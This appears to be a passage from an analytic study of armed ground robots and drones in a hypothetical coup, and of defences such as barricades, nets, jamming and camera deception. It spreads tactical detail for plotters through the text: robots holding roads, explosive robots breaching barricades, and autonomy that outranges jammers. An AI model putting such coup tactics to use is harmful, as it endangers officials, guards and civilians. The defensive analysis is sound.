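In the summer of 2025, a single Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun held a road junction against repeated Russian assaults for 45 days, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). The Third Army Corps called this Ukraine's first fully robotic defence of a position. The robot, a Droid TW 12.7, fires 12.7 mm bullets. Aerial drones watched the area continuously and sent the robot's operator the positions of approaching soldiers.

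The case shows that a robot with good surveillance can survive for weeks under attack. If its daily risk of being lost had been about 7.5 per cent, Khartiia's older and lower figure, its chance of lasting 45 days would have been about 3 per cent. At 25 per cent a day, the chance would have been a few in a million. Either sitting in a prepared position is much safer than driving to one, or this robot was very lucky. Both may be true, because armies publicise the robots that last and not those destroyed early. NC-13, the 3rd Assault Brigade's company of armed robots, has carried out more than 100 attacks, a source in the company told Agence France-Presse in a report published by the South China Morning Post. That figure does not show how many of the attacks succeeded.

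Forty-five days is far longer than plotters need. If they got one such robot to a crossroads near the president's residence, it might keep loyal reinforcements away for the day or two that the rest of the army takes to choose a side. Batteries and ammunition would limit it, and a Ukrainian army spokesperson says there is never enough of either. During those 45 days, people must have recharged and reloaded the robot many times. Guards could wait for the plotters' robot to run short of power or ammunition, but that would give the plotters time to announce that they had won.

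Soldiers have also surrendered to robots. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine sent several small robots, each carrying 66 pounds (30 kg) of explosives, towards a Russian position. An aerial drone dropped a bomb, one robot drove in and blew itself up, and the others waited nearby. A cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" appeared above the trench, and two Russian soldiers climbed out and walked to the Ukrainian lines, according to the Deccan Herald. NV describes what seems to be the same attack, which the 3rd Assault Brigade carried out without infantry. In January 2026, three more Russians surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman, the Lowy Institute reports.

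Ukraine's defence minister, Fedorov, said that uncrewed systems had helped make more than 100 Russian soldiers surrender that winter. The total probably includes surrenders to aerial drones. Not every robot attack ends in surrender. 404 Media points out that The Wall Street Journal mentioned no surrenders in Khartiia's assault, and that the soldiers who entered the position afterwards found bodies.

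The two Russians in the trench had explosives close by and a drone above them. Palace guards would have less reason to surrender, because they would have walls around them, several ways out and some hope that other units were coming. But if plotters could film guards walking out with their hands up in front of a machine, the footage might persuade other units more than capturing the building would. Somebody would still have to meet and guard the prisoners, as Ukrainian soldiers did.

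### Streets and short distances

A loss rate from the front can't be applied to a city, since much of it may come from the length of the journey, and a drive across a capital is much shorter than a supply run. Suppose that robots near Kupiansk lose 30 per cent of their number on a 30 km round trip, and that the danger is the same all the way. They would lose about 1.2 per cent per kilometre, so if plotters unloaded 100 robots from vans 1 km from a ministry, they would lose about one on the way. This calculation doesn't predict losses in a city, because the danger there would be greatest in the last few hundred metres, where the guards are.

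Ukrainian units also shorten the exposed part of a robot's journey. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, Bidochko reports. The Third Army Corps uses heavy six-rotor drones to set robots down more than 10 km behind Russian lines, according to 24 Kanal. Over a much shorter distance, such a drone might lift a small robot across a barricade or into a courtyard.

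Paved streets also remove most of the terrain that stops robots in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press (2025) describes a video, posted that year by the 93rd Mechanized Brigade, in which robots with stabilised guns drive along paved roads and into the yards of houses near Dobropillya, firing to both sides. Aerial drones and artillery supported the robots. But streets take away the robots' advantage in range. A grenade launcher that reaches 2,200 m across a field can hit only what its operator can see, and in a city that view may end at the next corner. At that distance, the guards' rifles could reach the robot too.

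At 15 km/h, a robot covers 500 m in two minutes. An FPV drone crew on the guards' roof could in principle hit it in that time. If the crew took 30 seconds to notice the robot and launch, and each attack took another 30 seconds, one pilot could attack three robots before they reached the door. Even if every drone stopped its robot, stopping 17 robots would take six pilots. If the plotters sent all 100 at one building, the guards would need 34 pilots, which is more than the total of 33 guards.

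The guards' jammers could cut off the guards' own FPV drones, unless the drones are controlled by cable or use frequencies the jammers don't block. The plotters' FPV drones could also attack the guards' pilots on the roof, who would have to leave cover to launch.

Surveillance would be easier in some ways than in open country, because ministries already have cameras on their approaches and a paved street has no grass to hide a robot. But a van carrying robots looks like any other van, so the cameras may show nothing unusual until the doors open.

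A ground robot can carry a much bigger charge than an FPV drone, so stopping it early is more important. In May 2026 Ukraine's 100th Mechanized Brigade attacked a Russian shelter with three robots, according to 24 Kanal. One distracted the defenders while another delivered 300 kg of explosives. A 300 kg charge produces a given blast pressure about 4.6 times as far away as a 3 kg charge does, because that distance grows with the cube root of the charge. Shutters that stop an FPV drone's charge at the window would do little against a robot exploding at the foot of the wall. To keep the robot farther away, guards need to put obstacles in the street or disable the robot there.

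Robots that reach a building's door still have to clear the rooms inside. The Lowy Institute lists clearing urban buildings among the jobs for which Ukraine still needs soldiers, even though Ukraine has more experience with armed robots than almost anyone. Plotters without soldiers might therefore be able to surround a ministry, or blow a hole in it, long before they could search its rooms.

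## What can people without weapons do against a ground robot?

Unarmed people can slow most ground robots with stairs, locked doors, furniture and parked lorries if these are in place before the machines arrive. They can also tip over a small robot or cover its cameras, but only if they can approach without being shot. The evidence that this works comes almost entirely from cases involving unarmed machines and soldiers who mostly held their fire.

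### What stops wheels, tracks and legs

A wheel struggles to climb a step as high as its axle, because the edge of the step pushes the wheel backwards without lifting it. A robot with wheels 25 cm across can climb a step of a few centimetres but hardly one of 12 cm, and most stair steps are about 17 cm high. Tracks do better because they slope up at the front and can rest on several stair edges at once. Stair edges are usually about 33 cm apart, so a robot needs about 66 cm of track on the stairs to rest on two of them all the way up.

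Rubble can stop a robot if a lump of concrete is taller than the gap under its belly, because the robot can slide up onto it and hang there with its wheels or tracks spinning. In mud, a robot sinks if it presses too hard on the ground. Tracks spread the weight more widely than wheels, but robots with either can get stuck. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how two local cyclists hauled a stuck robot out with a rope. Ukraine's robots made 31,398 trips in October 2026, so this one case doesn't show how often robots get stuck.

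Most ground robots still use wheels or tracks because they are simple and cheap and spare parts are easy to find, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). Infantry can climb, jump and wade across obstacles that stop such robots.

Robots with legs avoid some of these limits. The British Army has tested the V60, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics. According to the British defence blog Think Defence, it has 55 cm of clearance under its body, moves at up to 3 metres per second and carries up to 10 kg. It could step over many things that stop a small wheeled robot, but it could carry only a small weapon, and most healthy adults could outrun it over a short distance. Humanoids could in principle also use ladders and door handles, but a machine on two feet falls more easily than one on four. Nobody knows how a humanoid would cope with a barricade under fire.

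| Obstacle | Small wheeled robot | Tracked robot | Robot dog | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Usually stops it | Climbs if its tracks are long enough | Climbs | Can climb, but may fall |
| Tight wire | Stops or snags it | Stops or snags it | May trip it; some can jump | May trip it |
| Rubble | Often strands it | Crosses some | Crosses some | Likely to fall |
| Deep mud | Sinks | Sinks less | Feet may sink | Feet may sink |
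| Shut, unlocked door | Stops it unless it can push through | The same | Can open it if it has an arm | Can probably open it |
| Locked, solid door | Needs explosives or tools | The same | The same | The same |

Wheeled robots can move through public buildings more easily than through trenches, because most public buildings have wheelchair ramps and many have automatic doors and lifts. Staff could lock the doors, block the ramps and switch off the lifts within minutes, which would put a president upstairs out of reach of most wheeled robots.

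### Barricades against small machines

Many ministries already have barriers against car bombs, but these may not keep robots out. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, warns in Defense News that small robots can slip between widely spaced barriers. Bollards typically stand a little over a metre apart to let wheelchairs through but stop cars, so a robot 70 cm wide could drive between them. A low robot may also fit under a parked lorry. A barricade against robots therefore has to be closed near the ground.

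The blog Think Defence suggests stretching one or two strands of steel wire rope across a robot's path. The wire needs no barbs, and 100 m of it weighs about 6 kg. The blog expects wire to work better than small ditches and take less time. It also suggests closing doorways with wire or whatever debris is at hand, and warns that some robot dogs could jump a simple fence. It gives no test results for these proposals.

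A robot carrying explosives can blow a barricade open. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician, writes for the Modern War Institute that Ukraine drives robots loaded with anti-tank mines into Russian trench lines and bunkers to make gaps in them. The plotters would lose a robot and some time at each barricade, but their other robots could follow through the gap. Several barricades some distance apart would use up more robots than a single thick one, though nobody should stand behind the first.

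Operators also lose time on ground that their robot can cross. In Afghanistan in 2013, Rivero spent nearly 40 minutes driving a tracked robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. None of its four cameras clearly showed what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres to compare the pictures. His team regularly lost the link when a building or ditch came between them and the robot, which was the most common reason their missions failed. Plotters would drive faster because they would not be trying to avoid setting off a bomb. Their aerial drones could show them the street from above, but would be much less help in a stairwell full of chairs.

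### Tipping a robot over or covering its cameras

On 6 March 2024 a man with a rifle fired at police officers in Barnstable, Massachusetts, and barricaded himself in a house. A state trooper sent in Spot, a remotely controlled robot dog made by Boston Dynamics. It searched the two upper floors and went down to the basement, where the man knocked it over, according to the Massachusetts State Police's *MSP Robot Dog 'Roscoe' Takes Bullets for His Human Law Enforcement Partners* (2024). He started up the stairs, but Spot righted itself and the trooper walked it up behind him. The man knocked it down again and shot it three times, disabling it. He then fired at a small tracked robot outside and missed.

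Knocking the robot over delayed it for less time than he needed to climb a flight of stairs. He could also stand next to it safely because it was unarmed.

Whether people can tip over a heavier machine depends on its shape as well as its weight. If it doesn't slide, the force needed to tip it sideways is roughly

robot's weight × (half its width ÷ height of the push)

In 2017 police in Mountain View, California, arrested a man on suspicion of knocking over a security robot that weighed about 300 pounds (136 kg). The model was about 1.5 m tall and 0.9 m wide. To tip it over by pushing 1.2 m above the ground, a person would need a force equal to the weight of 51 kg, which a strong adult can manage. Passers-by have also kicked and tipped over delivery robots, which usually weigh much less.

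Combat robots tend to be lower and wider. If one weighed 600 kg, was 1.4 m wide and could be pushed no higher than 0.8 m above the ground, people would need a force equal to the weight of 525 kg to tip it over. That would take ten or eleven people pushing together on the same side, each as hard as the man in Mountain View.

People can also stop a robot by jamming something solid into its wheels or tracks, or block its operator's view by throwing a cloth over its cameras. Either way, somebody has to come within arm's length. Paint or powder from a fire extinguisher can cover the cameras from a few metres away. But the operator may have a second camera or a drone overhead, and a robot with covered cameras can still fire its gun.

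### Why driverless taxis stop

In 2023 activists in San Francisco disabled dozens of driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes how the car flashes its lights and stays where it is until somebody removes the cone. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist who studied open-source driving software, told KQED that developers can make such cars as cautious as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. The delay was usually short, as activists found that company crews could arrive within ten minutes, Mission Local reported.

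Similar methods still worked in autumn 2026. A man in Denver repeatedly blocked Waymo's driverless taxis with his Toyota, trapped them with traffic cones and threw eggs at them, according to Tangermann (2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Stumpf (*Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*) reports that police put the number of eggings at about 30.

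Cones and roadblocks do not always stop self-driving cars. According to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger said that their Waymo drove through the cones at motorway roadworks in May 2026 and then sped up. Woodard (2026) reports in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* that another Waymo tried to get around police cars holding back traffic in San Francisco.

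Crowds have stopped the taxis too. On 4 July 2026, Waymos in San Francisco struggled with the growing numbers of cars and pedestrians, and by the end of the fireworks some stood immobilised in traffic lanes. The city's mayor complained about this in a letter quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). In Los Angeles in June 2025, protesters surrounded five Waymos lined up on one street, slashed their tyres, tore off doors and set three of the cars on fire, according to OODA Loop. Video later showed the charred remains of all five (CBS News, *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles*, 2025).

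A car weighing about two tonnes could have forced its way past most of these people. The taxis stayed still because their makers had programmed them to avoid hitting anyone, and plotters could leave that rule out of their robots. The traffic jam in San Francisco is more relevant to armed robots, because the stalled taxis blocked key streets for everyone behind them. A robot stuck in a doorway or on a staircase could block the robots behind it in the same way.

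### Furniture in Seoul

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television at 10:30 p.m., according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea* (2024). Parliament could demand that he lift it, but 151 members had to reach the chamber and vote before soldiers got to them. Police were already blocking the gates. The Korea Times (2024) reported that three helicopters flew over the building at about 11:40 p.m. and that armed soldiers then tried to storm it.

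Staff at South Korea's National Assembly piled desks and chairs against the main entrance, and CCTV footage described in Gulf News' *Soldiers vs office chairs* shows them also using sofas. The soldiers, who had assault rifles and night-vision goggles, broke in through windows instead. In The Asia Business Daily's *Chief Park Taejin Stands Against Martial Law Troops at the National Assembly*, Park, a party leader's chief of staff, recalls being pushed back to the last wooden door before the chamber. As soldiers were breaking the door with a crowbar, he sprayed them with a fire extinguisher, and the powder clouded their view for a few seconds. At 1:01 a.m. all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and President Yoon lifted it at 4:30.

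Lawmakers voted 81 minutes after the helicopters arrived. The Asia Business Daily credits Park and his fellow aides with winning lawmakers the time they needed, but the furniture barricade can't explain the whole delay. People in the building feared that the soldiers would open fire, according to a reporter's account in the same newspaper, *Seeing Fully Armed Soldiers in the National Assembly*. The soldiers did not shoot anyone, although a few shots would probably have cleared the entrance.

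Ground robots would have had different strengths and weaknesses from soldiers against the same furniture. Most wheeled robots could not have climbed through a window, and extinguisher powder on a lens might have blinded a robot for longer than it blinded a soldier, who can wipe his goggles. But a robot carrying explosives could have blown in the last door and killed the people leaning against it.

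### Lorries and tanks in Turkey

Turkish local governments used much heavier barricades against the coup attempt of July 2016. Esen and Gumuscu (2017), in *Turkey*, describe how authorities in the city of Uşak, and later in other places, parked construction equipment across the gates of military bases. In Istanbul alone, authorities used about 6,000 lorries and earthmovers to close roads, helipads and communications sites. At Mamak in Ankara, thousands of people blocked the gate of an army base and its tanks never got out. The ruling party's district office there had contacted 105,000 members within half an hour of the first news, so an existing organisation did much to gather the crowd.

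This would be harder to copy against robots, because everybody in Mamak knew where the tanks were, but plotters could keep robots in a warehouse or in unmarked vans. Once the vans were moving, lorries could still close the streets around a ministry. A tank crushed cars as it drove through five lanes of stationary traffic towards the Bosphorus Bridge, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Brutality of Turkey’s failed coup caught on phones, social media*. Most ground robots are far too light to crush a car, let alone a loaded lorry.

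*4 ways Turks stopped tanks during the failed coup* (2016), from Turkey's state broadcaster TRT World, lists methods that people used against individual tanks. Civilians lay down in front of the tanks, covered their windows and cameras with flags, wedged concrete bricks between their road wheels, and stuffed T-shirts into their exhaust pipes. The bricks would also work on many tracked robots, and covering the cameras would work unless the operator had another view. Lying down works only if the driver is unwilling to run people over. Blocking the exhaust drove out the crew by filling the tank with fumes, but an electric robot has no exhaust or crew. The encounters involving bricks and flags ended when the soldiers inside surrendered, but a stranded robot could go on shooting.

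TRT World acknowledges that many soldiers were not yet killing civilians when this began. Other soldiers did kill civilians. Esen and Gumuscu count 173 civilians, 62 police officers and five loyal soldiers among the dead, including two people operating the machines that blocked the roads. The official total is now 253 killed and more than 2,700 injured, according to *Türkiye marks 10th anniversary of 2016 coup attempt* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Soldiers killed 34 civilians on one Istanbul bridge, according to *Flags adorn bridges as Türkiye prepares to mark failed coup attempt* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Helicopters also fired on crowds, according to the scholar Drew Holland Kinney, and street barricades don't protect people from helicopter fire.

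The crowds kept coming despite the shooting. Esen and Gumuscu think this undermined the plotters' morale, helped to break up their forces and may have persuaded cautious officers not to join them. Robots have no morale to undermine, but the officers deciding whether to join would still be human. Singh's view that heavy violence suggests a weak position would also apply to violence by robots.

### If the robot shoots

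Running towards an armed robot across open ground is close to suicidal. A person running at 6 metres per second needs more than eight seconds to cover 50 metres, and a machine gun firing ten rounds a second can fire over 80 in that time. A large enough crowd might reach the robot and overturn it, but many people would die. Surrounding a robot that carries explosives is worse, since the operator can set off the charge once enough people are close.

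Somebody waiting behind a door or round a corner would have a better chance of reaching a robot before its operator reacted. They could still be killed if the operator noticed them in time, and armed guards are better placed to take that risk. Unarmed people are safest if they lock doors, block stairwells and park lorries in the way before the robots arrive, and then get out of their line of fire.

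A crowd could protect a building if the plotters were unwilling to kill people on camera, but the crowd can't know beforehand whether they are. In Turkey, some soldiers handed over their weapons when they met civilians. Someone operating a robot remotely might also refuse to fire, but they would not be face to face with the crowd and could not hand it a weapon. A fully autonomous robot would not need an operator to decide whether to fire.

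### What an hour or two is worth

Suppose staff at one building in the reference case put six barricades between the street and the president's floor. If the plotters need one explosive robot and ten minutes to get through each, the barricades delay the attack by an hour and use up six of the 16 or 17 ground robots sent there. If the plotters sent all 100 robots to that building, they would have 94 left, but the delay would still be about an hour because the robots would have to use the same doors and stairwells one after another. The ten minutes is an assumption, and robots that could attack through several entrances at once would need less time.

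An hour and 21 minutes was enough for the vote in Seoul. In Turkey, the coup attempt began at about 10 p.m. and President Erdoğan appeared on television just after midnight, so the plotters had about two hours to capture him before he could call people into the streets. A loyal army column travelling at 40 km/h covers 80 km in two hours, but its soldiers first have to wake up, hear what is happening and decide to come.

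A delay helps only if the defenders use it. In Seoul, the speaker went ahead with the formal procedure for the vote while aides fought soldiers outside the chamber. Officials shut in a ministry with no broadcast line, no vote to hold and no loyal unit on its way would gain little from an extra hour.

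## What still works against machines that need no operator?

Nets, walls, gunfire and barricades work whether a person or a program is steering the machine. Jamming and takeover become less effective as software does more of the operator's job. In late 2026 most armed drones and robots still needed an operator for part of the attack, but a growing number no longer needed one for the last several hundred metres to the target.

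### From remote control to full autonomy

Under remote control, an operator steers the machine all the way. With terminal guidance, the operator flies a drone to within sight of the target and marks the target on the screen, then software steers the last stretch. Under full autonomy, a person sends the machine out, and it navigates, picks a target and attacks without further help.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules for Ukrainian drones, uses a finer scale in Latent Space's *The Next War Is Already Here. The West Isn't Ready*. Level one is terminal guidance, usually over about the last 500 m. At level two the software drops bombs, at level three it detects targets and decides to attack, at level four it navigates, and at level five it also takes off and lands.

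The simplest terminal guidance, often called pixel lock, stores the patch of the picture that the operator marked, looks for the closest match in each new frame, and steers to keep that match in the middle. It does not recognise what the patch shows. Besides countering jamming, it helps when a diving drone drops behind a hill or building, which can cut the radio link and the pilot's view for the last 20 to 60 m.

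Terminal guidance went from rare to common in about two years. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) puts the number of AI-enabled drones at about 10,000 out of 2.4 million, or 0.4 per cent, in what seems to be 2024. By July 2026 Ukraine was using them widely, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Trench Art, 2026). *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (The Strategist, 2026) reports that Russia now fits terminal guidance to Molniya drones and a version of the Shahed, and that the cheapest Ukrainian module costs $150. Feldstein warns that the cheapest modules don't work very well. None of these sources gives the AI-enabled share of all drones for late 2026.

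Full autonomy is much rarer. Bidochko cites an estimate of at most 1 per cent, which the head of Ark Robotics, a Ukrainian robot maker, gave in a December 2025 interview. Armies "want a hundred percent reliability and the AI is just not there", he said in Business Insider's *Ukrainian robotics company says autonomy in defense is overhyped* (2025). Bidochko adds that most ground robots sold as autonomous follow set paths or steer around trivial obstacles, while people make the important decisions.

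The figure may already be too low for aerial drones. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian V2U, a drone that identifies and selects its own targets, near Pokrovsk in October 2025. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and hit a target without an operator. Yet *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, from Euromaidan Press, cites more than a dozen developers, drone makers and analysts who said nobody had combined all of these abilities reliably. Azhnyuk, who sells the technology, says full autonomy is already happening. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as full autonomy, since he compares it to firing a shell, where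 a person chooses the area and the drone does the rest.

An average across the front is also a poor guide to what plotters would send. An army wants reliable software partly because a mistake can kill its own soldiers. Plotters with no soldiers in the area might accept far more mistakes, although a drone that killed children on live television would hurt them politically. A presidential palace is also an easier target, because it doesn't move and its position is on public maps. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years, which is about the size of force a coup might involve.

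### What terminal guidance does to the hit rate

The most often quoted figure is from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which reports that the success rate of attacks rose from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Kirichenko (2025) gives a much higher starting rate. Azhnyuk describes the experience of one Ukrainian soldier, call sign Grom, who uses modules made by Azhnyuk's company. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* cites Russia's claim for the Lancet, a winged attack drone.

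| Account | Hit rate without AI guidance | Hit rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | About 80% |
| Grom, in Latent Space | 20% | 71% |
| Russia's Lancet, in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* | Not given | 77.7% |

The four estimates agree fairly well on the rate with guidance but differ widely on the rate without it, so the improvement could be anything from less than double to eightfold. One estimate comes from a seller and another from an army at war. Azhnyuk himself wants standard tests for these systems, like those developers use to compare language models.

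Of the 50 drones sent to each building in the reference case, seven or eight would hit at a 15 per cent hit rate, and 37 or 38 at 75 per cent. The real gap would probably be smaller, because the lower rate comes from pilots attacking vehicles and soldiers under heavy jamming, and a ministry is much easier to hit than a truck. Guidance would help plotters most if they wanted to hit a particular window.

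### Which defences keep their force

| Defence | Against terminal guidance | Against full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Works only before the operator locks on | Does nothing to a machine acting alone |
| Taking over the control link | Works only before the lock | Fails unless the machine still accepts commands |
| Gunfire | Works | Works |
| Nets, walls and shut doors | Work | Work |
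| Barricades against ground robots | Work | Work, perhaps better |
| Running down the battery | Works | Works unless the machine can land and wait |

Jamming stops a drone with terminal guidance only if it breaks the link before the operator locks on to the target. In the earlier example, a 10-watt jammer at the target building broke a protected link when the drone was about 480 m away, too late if the operator had locked on at 500 m. If the link were unprotected and failed as soon as the noise matched the operator's signal, the same jammer would break it at about 1.5 km, well before the lock. But according to *Engines of war*, some guidance can take over at 2 km or more, before the jammer would break either link.

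Jamming regains some of its effectiveness in streets, because a drone coming in over the rooftops may not have the right façade in view until it is 100 m away, and its pilot needs the link until then. A fully autonomous drone never needs that link, and if it navigates by camera, spoofing its satellite position won't help either.

Defenders can take over a machine only if it accepts commands. Plotters might want to keep a way to call off an attack, for instance if the president surrendered, and defenders could try to imitate those commands. If the plotters gave up that option, their machines would be safe from takeover, but they couldn't stop them either.

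Seeing gunfire may scare a human pilot into turning away or making a mistake, but it has no such effect on a program. However, a drone guided by simple pixel lock flies fairly directly at its target, so a guard close to that target has an easier shot than at a drone that swerves.

Nets still work against autonomous drones, though these drones may become better at finding a way round them. Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) for late October describes a new Russian drone, the Koshchei, with AI, cameras and obstacle avoidance. These could help it enter a netted road through the open end, a gap that a net closed on every side does not have.

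Barricades may even work better against machines that have no operator. An operator who sees a stairwell full of chairs can decide to push one aside or try another entrance, but Bidochko's account suggests that most current robots would need a person to make that choice. Batteries still run out, but a drone that can land on a roof, switch off its motors and take off again when a door opens could wait much longer than one that has to circle.

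### Fooling the camera

A machine without an operator depends on its sensors, so defenders can try to deceive them. The method has to suit the software. Pixel lock follows a patch of the image that a person has already chosen, so defenders can defeat it by hiding or changing that patch during the approach. Recognition software picks out the target itself, so defenders can prepare for it days ahead.

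Smoke can break a drone's lock by covering the patch it is tracking. Arkeus (2026), a company that sells alternative sensors, lists smoke, dust and haze among the conditions in which traditional sensors fail. Smoke is more useful to a moving car than to a palace, because a drone that loses sight of a building and flies straight on will still hit it. Smoke also stops guards armed with shotguns from seeing the drone. Glare from a low sun or a floodlight can saturate a camera's sensor so that it records only white, but it hardly affects a thermal camera, which measures heat.

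Camouflage and decoys exploit the lack of detail in a drone's camera image at long range. At 500 m, a camera 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree view covers a strip 1,000 m across, or about 1.6 m per pixel. A truck 6 m long takes up about four pixels and a person less than one. At 50 m, the truck takes up 38 pixels and a person about three. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when a target is only a few pixels across. A palace façade 60 m long fills 38 pixels even at 500 m, so guards have little hope of hiding the building. They have a better chance of hiding which room the president is in, by drawing every curtain and lighting several rooms alike.

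#### Evidence from the field

Russia put tyres and fresh paint on its aircraft after Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone attack on its bomber bases in June 2025. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that this might confuse a drone whose software relies on a clean outline to recognise aircraft. She did not say how many aircraft it saved. Targeting software also fails on its own. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet drone lock on to an armoured vehicle and veer away at the last moment, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see.

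These failures may not last. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* said the drones could not yet hit moving trucks, but by July 2026 Trench Art described autonomous drones battering Russian supply lines. The head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre told The Strategist that Ukraine's video-analysis software now detects about 70 per cent of enemy equipment, in an average of 2.2 seconds. *Engines of war* says AI can see through decoys and camouflage that would fool people, but it gives no figures, and the missed tanks suggest otherwise.

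#### Evidence from demonstrations and laboratories

Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press a program that identified Russian vehicles with confidence scores above 80 per cent. The scores rose to 90 per cent for some vehicles in the foreground and fell for those farther away. The program generates these scores itself, and they can be high even when the identification is wrong. Hipp demonstrated it on a computer, not on a drone under fire.

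In laboratories, computer scientists have designed printed patterns that make recognition software overlook a person or misread a road sign. They usually calculate a pattern by testing small changes against a particular program and keeping those that lower its score. Guards would not have the plotters' program to test against. The camera also has to be able to make out the pattern, and at 500 m the camera in the example would blur a poster 1.5 m wide into a single pixel. The field accounts from Ukraine describe paint, tyres and snow but not such patterns, so relying on the patterns to protect anyone would be rash.

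### Swarms, shown and announced

A swarm, in the technical sense, is a group of machines that exchange information and divide up the work, so that two don't attack the same window and another takes over when one is lost. Fifty drones with fifty pilots are not a swarm in this sense. If 50 drones each pick one of a building's 80 windows at random, they will attack about 37 different windows on average, whereas a coordinated swarm could attack 50.

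The better reason to coordinate drones is timing, because guards struggle most when drones arrive together. But plotters could achieve this without a swarm by planning each drone's route and arrival time in advance, since a building stays in one place. Drone light shows already fly thousands of machines this way.

There is little public evidence of true swarms in combat. The Strategist reports that Russia has equipped drones with mesh networking, in which nearby drones relay a signal. Mesh networking makes the link harder to jam, but its use does not show that the drones assign targets among themselves. Tucker (2026), in *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, says that Ukraine combines autonomy and swarming to recapture territory, but does not say how many machines took part. Ark Robotics is developing Frontier, a system to let thousands of drones and ground robots work together with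 little human involvement. The company does not describe it as fully autonomous, according to *Ukrainian robotics company says autonomy in defense is overhyped*. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has predicted that swarms will transform the war by 2027.

A swarm also gives jammers a signal to attack again, because its drones have to communicate with each other. *Drone Wars Endgame* (RussellThor, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed laser links between drones to avoid this. A commenter who defended the idea added that drones that lost contact would keep fighting, but less effectively. Jamming a swarm of 50 drones might therefore cause several to attack the same window, but the guards would still have to deal with all 50.

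### Weapons that nobody has built yet

All the evidence so far comes from machines that people designed, but the coup scenarios assume weapons designed by AI much better than today's. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could run at least a billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Such a project could put far more labour into weapons research than the whole world does now. If it produced thousands of drones the size of a large insect, the record of shotguns and nets against FPV drones might be worthless as evidence.

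The objection is right about shotguns. In the earlier example, a cartridge put about 13 pellets into an FPV drone with 300 square centimetres of solid parts. A drone a tenth as long, about 3 cm across, would have a hundredth of that area and be hit by 0.13 pellets on average, so roughly one shot in eight would hit it. A shotgun would be of little use against a thousand such drones. Drones this small could also fly through the holes of a net meant for FPV drones.

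However, a smaller drone carries less, flies more slowly and stores less energy. If every dimension falls to a tenth, weight and payload fall to a thousandth, so 1.5 kg of explosive becomes 1.5 g. That could still injure or kill somebody at very close range, but it would do little to a steel shutter or a solid door. Speed falls roughly with the square root of length, so a design that flew at 100 km/h would manage about 32 km/h and make almost no progress into a stiff wind. The battery is the tightest limit. A 100 watt-hour battery would shrink to 0.1 watt-hours, enough to run a 5-watt onboard computer for 72 seconds with nothing left for the motors.

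Better AI could improve some of these numbers, for example by designing a chip that needs a hundredth of the power or by having a larger drone carry the small ones to the building. Human engineers have improved batteries slowly. *Battlefield Asymmetric Robotic Threat* (Korpela, Bennett and Maxwell, 2016) gave small drones about 20 minutes in the air, and Azhnyuk gives a Mavic about 30 today. But a decade of human progress may be a poor guide to what a billion AI researchers could do in a year. No designer can change the limit on how much energy a gram of explosive releases, or the fact that a machine has to get through a wall before it can hurt anyone behind it.

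The most dangerous force would combine larger machines that break doors and windows with small ones that follow them in. Guards could still shoot at the larger machines and delay them with barricades. Several closed doors in a row would help more than one strong outer wall, because the attackers would have to bring a large machine to each door.

Plotters would also need more than a weapon design. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes camera-based navigation for Ukrainian drones, told Euromaidan Press that matching terrain to stored pictures was "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well". Plotters would have to test their machines outside a simulation and then manufacture thousands of them, and both steps give other people a chance to notice. In Forethought's scenario of a secret automated factory, there are no workers who might talk, but the factory would still need deliveries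 of motors and explosives.

Defenders may have AI too. Azhnyuk says developers in Ukraine and Russia are experimenting with hand-held launchers that fire a small guided interceptor at an FPV drone. A guard who noticed a drone 200 m away, approaching at 100 km/h, would have about seven seconds to point and fire, and the onboard software would do the aiming. Euromaidan Press reports that automatic gun turrets are becoming practical as well. Lasers need no ammunition, but a salesman told Azhnyuk that a 10-kilowatt model takes about three seconds to stop each FPV drone, so it would stop about three of 50 arriving within ten seconds.

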